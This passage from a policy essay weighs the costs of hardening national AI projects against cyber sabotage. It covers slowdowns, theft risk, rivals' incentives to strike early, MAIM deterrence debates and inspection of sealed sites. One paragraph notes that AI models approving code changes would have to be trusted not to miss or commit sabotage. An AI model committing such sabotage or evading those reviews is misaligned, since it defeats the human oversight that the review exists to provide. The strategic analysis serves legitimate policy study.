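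### A threat can cause delay without an attack

A rival can benefit from this slowdown without attacking. If it convinces a project that severe sabotage is likely, the project may harden and take 15 months to do a year's work. The rival then gains three months without using its hidden access or secret software or risking a war.

In the example, hardening shortens the expected time to completion only if the chance of a severe attack is above about 47%. Hardening is therefore the better choice on average if the project thinks a threatened severe attack is as likely as not to happen. A project especially worried about the worst outcome would harden at a lower probability.

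In Dean's scenario, China isolates its researchers because it fears that American cyberattacks could decide the race. Yet in December 2026, when China is already building the isolated site, sabotage slows its project by only 2%. Even precautions that stopped all of that sabotage would produce a net gain at that point only if they slowed the project by less than 2%. China is preparing for attacks that it expects later, and it loses time before they arrive. Dean gives no separate estimate of this loss.

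A threat of sabotage slows a project only if the target believes it, and a project with a narrow lead may ignore it. The threat also adds little delay if the project would have hardened anyway, for instance to prevent theft. A threat made years in advance may even be counterproductive, because the target can then prepare cheaply and without rushing. The largest delay would come from a threat that frightened a project into hurried measures late in its work.

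### Ways to reduce the slowdown

People who favour hardening have good replies to much of this. One is that preparing early makes hardening less disruptive. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short essay for chief information security officers, lists projects that a company could start long before it needs an air gap. It could lay extra network cables and leave them unused. With its employees' consent, it could record which websites they rely on and find replacements, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also let engineers try a secure way of working with the weights while they kept using the old one, and improve it in response to their complaints. If the company waited until security was urgent, it would have to make everyone use whatever it could build quickly.

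Nevo argues similarly that developing the tools for SL5 does not slow AI progress, since nobody has to use them yet. This preparation should greatly reduce one-off delays. It can also reduce ongoing delays by removing needless friction, but reviewing code and keeping teams apart will still slow work, because the delay is inherent in those measures.

Another reply is that only a small core of the project needs the strictest protection. Suppose a fifth of the work happens in weight enclaves, where the rules halve its speed. If the stages of work follow one another, a year's work then takes 14.4 months, a hardening slowdown of about 17%. Applying the same rules to everything would stretch it to 24 months.

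Sealing only a small core also leaves more of the project exposed to sabotage. If sealing cut the sabotage slowdown from 40% to 25% rather than to 10%, the largest hardening slowdown worth accepting would fall from 33% to 20%. In this example, the small core would barely be worth sealing.

The most interesting reply is that automation would reduce the slowdown. Once AI models do most of the research, a project needs fewer people, so it loses less by keeping staff away from conferences, moving them to the desert and putting them through background checks. Dean expects the leading American developer to cut the number of people with access to its most valuable secrets from 2,000 in December 2026 to about 100 a year later. A project that generates its own ideas and code also has less reason to import them.

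However, automation can make other security rules slow the project by a larger proportion. Suppose a change takes nine days of work and one day of approval, so approval accounts for 10% of the time. If AI does the work ten times as fast and approval still takes a day, approval accounts for 53%. The project also loses more progress from each day its computers are stopped if it would have done more research in that day. The project could let AI models approve the changes, but it would then have to trust them not to miss sabotage or commit it.

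AI assistants' access to information also needs to be compartmentalized. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal secrets to staff who are not supposed to have them. Restricting what each assistant can see would prevent this, but would lose some of the advantage of a model that knows the entire project. Automation therefore helps most where the burden comes from vetting, housing and watching people, and least where every result has to wait for a human decision.

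### A slower project can keep a larger lead

A project's lead depends on more than its speed, because a rival can also catch up by stealing. According to IAPS, model weights take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and labour to produce, but a thief can easily use them. Stolen know-how can be valuable for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were eight months out of date could double what its chips achieved by stealing current methods.

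In the earlier example, the project with a six-month lead and a 20% hardening slowdown has three months of its lead left after a year's work. Without hardening, it might have had almost none left if a rival had stolen its finished model. Assuming that hardening reliably prevents theft and that a theft wipes out the whole lead, hardening preserves more of the lead on average if the chance of theft without it exceeds 50%. If hardening still left a 20% chance of theft, that threshold would rise to 60%.

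Dean's November 2024 poll suggests that specialists take such a theft seriously. Of the 27 participants, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a leading model from an American company before 2030. That statement covers every American company over about five years, so the risk to one project in one year would be lower.

A project that would isolate its network and vet its staff anyway to prevent theft has already accepted most of the slowdown from hardening against sabotage. It only has to decide whether preventing sabotage justifies the further delay from measures such as reviewing training data and keeping more backups. That delay may well be small enough to accept even if the attacker is weak.

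## What rivals do when the cyber route narrows

Hardening a national AI project against cyber sabotage doesn't remove the fears that made a rival government want to sabotage it. The rival can attack before the hardening is complete, recruit insiders, withhold supplies, threaten physical force, speed up its own project or negotiate. Hardening can therefore make a project safer from cyber sabotage without making it safer overall.

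Suppose that hardening cuts the chance of serious cyber sabotage from 30% to 10%, and that such sabotage would delay the project by three months. Hardening then prevents 0.6 months of delay on average. If a missile strike would set the project back 18 months, hardening causes more delay than it prevents once it raises the chance of a strike by more than about three percentage points. Other countries have even more reason to dislike replacing cyber sabotage with missile strikes, because a strike could start a war.

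### Supplies, force and catching up

Recruiting insiders is the nearest substitute for hacking, but it is slow. Withholding supplies can be quicker. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Blocking supplies works best while the project is under construction, since a finished site needs mainly spare parts. The United States has less left to withhold from China because it already restricts China's access to advanced chips, while China could still hold back transformers and cooling equipment.

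A rival could also bluff. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might falsely claim to have planted malicious code in an American training run, to deter the United States from using the model for military purposes. A project that signs its code and records where its data came from could investigate such a claim more easily than an ordinary company.

Physical force is the most dangerous substitute, and saboteurs did turn to explosives at Natanz. A project could put its data centres underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that this would slow construction, make cooling difficult, leave less money for chips, and make outdated chips very hard to replace. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction. Long before the project was running, it could threaten infrastructure unrelated to AI, which burying the data centres would not protect.

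In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That is a good argument about a whole industry, but a national project that moved its best chips to three or four sealed sites would have only three or four main targets. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), similarly thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack. Concentrating a national project to keep out hackers could make the project easier to bomb, unless it kept spare capacity elsewhere.

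A rival's least aggressive response is to try to catch up. Mueller notes that China may be content to follow the United States closely and copy what works, in which case an attack would be counterproductive and espionage would be the priority. But hardening also obstructs espionage. A rival that might have tolerated the project because it expected to steal the finished model has less reason to do so once theft looks impossible. It could instead try to speed up its own development, though Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that competition encourages developers to neglect safety and security.

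### The incentive to strike early

Hardening takes months or years, and the rival knows that some of its attacks will work less well afterwards. The rival may not yet know whether the project is dangerous. If it waits to find out, it might avoid a needless attack, but a later attack would be more likely to fail.

Let *p* be the probability that the project is a real threat, *L* the loss to the rival if a threatening project succeeds, and *C* the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. An attack succeeds with probability *q*₀ before hardening and *q*₁ afterwards. Attacking at once costs the rival *C* + (1 − *q*₀)*pL* on average. Waiting, and attacking only if the threat proves real, costs *p*[*C* + (1 − *q*₁)*L*]. Attacking at once is better if

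*q*₀ − *q*₁ > *C*(1 − *p*) / (*pL*).

If hardening made no difference to an attack's chance of success, the left side would be zero and the rival would do better to wait. With *p* at 30%, an attack that costs a fifth of *L* is worth launching early only if hardening would cut its chance of success by more than 47 percentage points. For an attack that costs a twentieth of *L*, a cut of 12 points is enough. A rival is therefore more likely to launch an attack early if it is cheap and deniable. Mueller adds that deterrence by denial (discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed) works poorly when an attempt costs almost nothing.

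The formula also separates two kinds of hardening that people often discuss together. An air gap and vetted staff do not stop missiles, so a rival can hold its missiles back until it knows more. Burying the site would also make missiles less effective, which would give the rival a reason to use them before construction finished. A project that stays above ground is easier to destroy, but it gives a nervous rival less reason to strike soon.

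A rival can also use the construction period to place an agent on the site or tamper with equipment, and decide later whether to do any damage. This is less drastic than an immediate attack. But if the builders discover the tampering, they can't know what the rival intended, and their government may treat it as an attack anyway.

A project can weaken the incentive to strike early by preparing before it has anything worth attacking. The SL5 Task Force's plan for early preparation and a quick switch would also help with this. Tightening security in small steps would avoid giving the rival a single date after which its chances collapse. The threat of retaliation raises *C*, but by less if the victim can't trace the attack.

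The loss *L* depends on what the rival believes AI can do. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal. A nuclear-armed rival that agreed with him could expect to survive finishing second. If its leaders instead believed AI companies' boasts about decisive military power, they might attack to prevent an advantage that would never have emerged.

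### Whether vulnerability keeps the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain open to sabotage by other great powers, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country that could block its enemy's missiles might be more willing to fire its own, so each side accepted some vulnerability to reassure the other.

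Hendrycks and Khoja say that others could see hardening as a drastic escalation. If a state keeps hardening its project and refuses demands for transparency, they argue, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. They also warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

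This argument overstates how strongly hardening suggests a wish to dominate. A company or government with no such wish still has good reasons to harden a project, such as keeping criminals from stealing a model that can hack. The missile-defence comparison works only if the protected project is dangerous to the rival. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring overwhelming power will see the air gap as part of a weapon, but it will look like ordinary security to someone who expects gradual economic gains from AI.

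In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI projects would stay vulnerable to sabotage or that threats to sabotage them would be credible. Cyberattacks may not stop development completely, and a project can rebuild or move its training elsewhere. A country may also hesitate to attack for fear of retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, promises massive retaliation for sabotage, and makes its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules.

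Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it, because the victim loses the project either way. That is a fair answer about attribution, but it doesn't address the objection that attacks may fail. A project that expects to survive sabotage has much less reason to stop.

Mazarr had criticised MAIM in 2025 with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They pointed out that giving up an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat may not persuade anyone to stop. They also feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity without knowing when the danger point had come. The result, in a phrase Mazarr quotes from their essay, could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden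 breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that even a state determined to continue would have to spend on hardening, so the threat alone would slow that state down.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that the United States harden, disperse and duplicate its systems. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, and that resilient AI systems could have a similar effect. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

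The nuclear comparison is also weak here because a protected AI project keeps improving, whereas a protected arsenal can sit unused for decades without changing the balance of power. Mazarr expects AI progress to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single advance gives one country control. If that is right, both sides can harden their projects and neither needs to panic. But if AI greatly speeds up its own development, hardening might protect a lead that grows until the rival can no longer respond.

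Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or force, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can find each step of the MAIM argument likely and still think the argument as a whole probably fails.

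### What a sealed project hides

Governments learn about a rival's AI from its networks, its staff and its products. Hardening blocks access to the networks and restricts access to the staff, and a project that keeps its models for internal use leaves rivals no products to study. Satellites still show buildings and power lines. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though the company was not working in a sealed facility.

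With poor information, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage a harmless programme, or it might overlook a new model design and do nothing while China pulled far ahead. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 collection, considers a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities more dangerous than the arrival of the technology.

Uncertainty also makes early attacks more attractive, because waiting is useful only if the rival expects to learn something. Suppose an attack costs a twentieth as much as *L* and has a 70% chance of success now but 50% after hardening. A rival that expects to find out in time whether the project is a threat should attack early only if it thinks the chance of a threat is more than 20%. A rival that expects to learn nothing should attack early if it thinks that chance is above about 7%.

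Secrecy can also hinder an attack, which is why Wildeford and Delaney include it in their alternative strategy. A rival that doesn't know which building holds the important work may waste its best attack on the wrong one. Secrecy thus makes the rival both more anxious and less capable, and it is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

Much of this secrecy serves to prevent theft and is not needed to protect against sabotage. A project worried mainly about sabotage could publish its models' test results without making its networks easier to enter. The rival might not believe the results, since AI Frontiers predicts that states will release false information that understates their progress.

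### Inspecting a site that keeps outsiders out

A hardened site is difficult to inspect under an agreement because hardening is meant to remove the risks posed by foreign visitors and outside devices, and a foreign inspector with a measuring device brings both. Without inspection, neither side can be confident that the other is complying. Delaney observes that each would then feel pressure to break the agreement first.

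Some checks don't require opening the boundary. Inspectors could measure a site's electricity use from outside, and sensors inside could send readings out through a data diode. These readings would show roughly how much computing the site did but might not distinguish one forbidden training run from many permitted experiments. The inspectors would need to know that the host had not altered the sensors, and the host would need to know that the sensors contained nothing hostile.

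Hardening can also help with inspection. A site that runs only signed code, logs every change and keeps an inventory of its chips already has the records an inspector would want, though it would be hard to get a rival to believe them. Two governments that wanted an agreement would be better off designing the inspection equipment together before either finished its site, because adding it later would mean changing systems they had just secured.

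### Security that stops criminals but not states

If vulnerability to other states keeps the peace, projects need security that stops terrorists and criminals from stealing a dangerous model but still lets great powers watch and disrupt the work. Hendrycks (2025), in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, recommends prioritizing security against terrorists over security against superpowers, and regards SL3 or SL4 as more important than SL5. Delaney suggests that people who prefer a world of mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence should oppose SL5, so that rivals can see more and have less need for missiles. People with the opposite preference should want to harden early.

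The gap between SL3 and SL5 attackers in RAND's levels, which seems to leave room for this compromise, is likely to shrink. SL5 attackers have much more money and staff, but AI is making skills that only states once had available to much smaller groups, as the Zero Energy test suggested. A project would have to keep raising its security to stop criminals, and might end up keeping out most states as well.

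A project cannot choose which state exploits a weakness in its security or what that state does with it. A weakness that lets China disrupt an American training run may also let Russia steal the model. Each use of a weakness helps the defender find and repair it, so sabotage may become harder with every attempt. In a crisis, the defender would be under great pressure to close any gap it knew about. The rival could not be sure that its access still worked without using it, and that doubt might lead it to use missiles instead.

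It may be more realistic for a project to guard its weights against every known attacker but leave its buildings above ground and its power supply exposed. Criminals could not steal the model, but a great power could still stop the work by force. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. This uneven protection is easier to maintain than a permanent weakness in software, because everyone can see that a building is above ground. But it pushes a rival from cyber sabotage towards force.

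### A sealed project announced a year ahead

Suppose a state with a six-month lead announces that it will move its AI development to a sealed site, which will take a year to complete. Until then, it keeps working at full speed in its ordinary data centres. The site will be above ground, and its security rules will slow the work by 20%. Its rival has nuclear weapons and can maintain its own pace.

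The table applies the main positions to this case. "Mutual vulnerability" is the view of Hendrycks and his co-authors, "denial and retaliation" is the alternative that Wildeford and Delaney describe, and "restraint and resilience" is Mazarr's.

| The rival's choice | Mutual vulnerability | Denial and retaliation | Restraint and resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage the existing data centres | Likely, starting small and getting more severe | May fail, and invites retaliation | Risks war over a gradual change |
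| Recruit insiders or withhold supplies | Early steps that show resolve | Slows the leader but may not stop it | Both sides should have spares and good security |
| Threaten a strike on the new site | Justified if the leader refuses transparency | The leader should threaten massive retaliation | Impractical and destabilising |
| Speed up its own project | Creates a second target for sabotage | Likely if it doubts that sabotage will work | Sensible, since it keeps the gap small |
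| Negotiate | The purpose of the earlier threats | Hard, because neither side can easily verify a deal | Start with promises not to attack |

The rival can learn something about the leader's progress from its own research, even if the leader's site is sealed. If both projects are following similar methods, the rival's models will be about as good after six months as the leader's were on the day of the announcement. The rival can then judge whether the leader's models were close to anything dangerous, and it still has six months before the site closes. This is a reason to wait, though a breakthrough during the year could make the comparison misleading.

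Suppose the move would cut the chance of successful cyber sabotage from 60% to 20%, and the rival thinks the project is 20% likely to be a real threat. By the earlier formula, an early cyberattack is worthwhile if its downside for the rival is less than a tenth of what the rival stands to lose. An untraceable attack might qualify. But it would have to delay the leader by six months to remove the lead, and a less successful attack could persuade the leader to seal its work sooner.

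A missile strike would work about as well after the move as before it, so the rival has no reason to rush into one. If the rival does nothing and both sides keep to these speeds, it catches up 30 months after the site opens because security slows the leader. The rival can wait if it expects steady progress, but not if it expects the leader's AI to start improving itself within the year. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that began a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse.

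Most of the positions therefore point to a mixture of spying, faster research and talks, with an early cyberattack as the main danger. The leader can make that mixture more likely by securing its existing data centres in stages before announcing anything, which would leave the rival less to gain from attacking that year. It could also offer power readings and inspections from the first day, and accept that the rival will harden its own project in return. A leader that wants a decisive victory will refuse to do this, and the rival would learn more about its intentions from that refusal than from the air gap.
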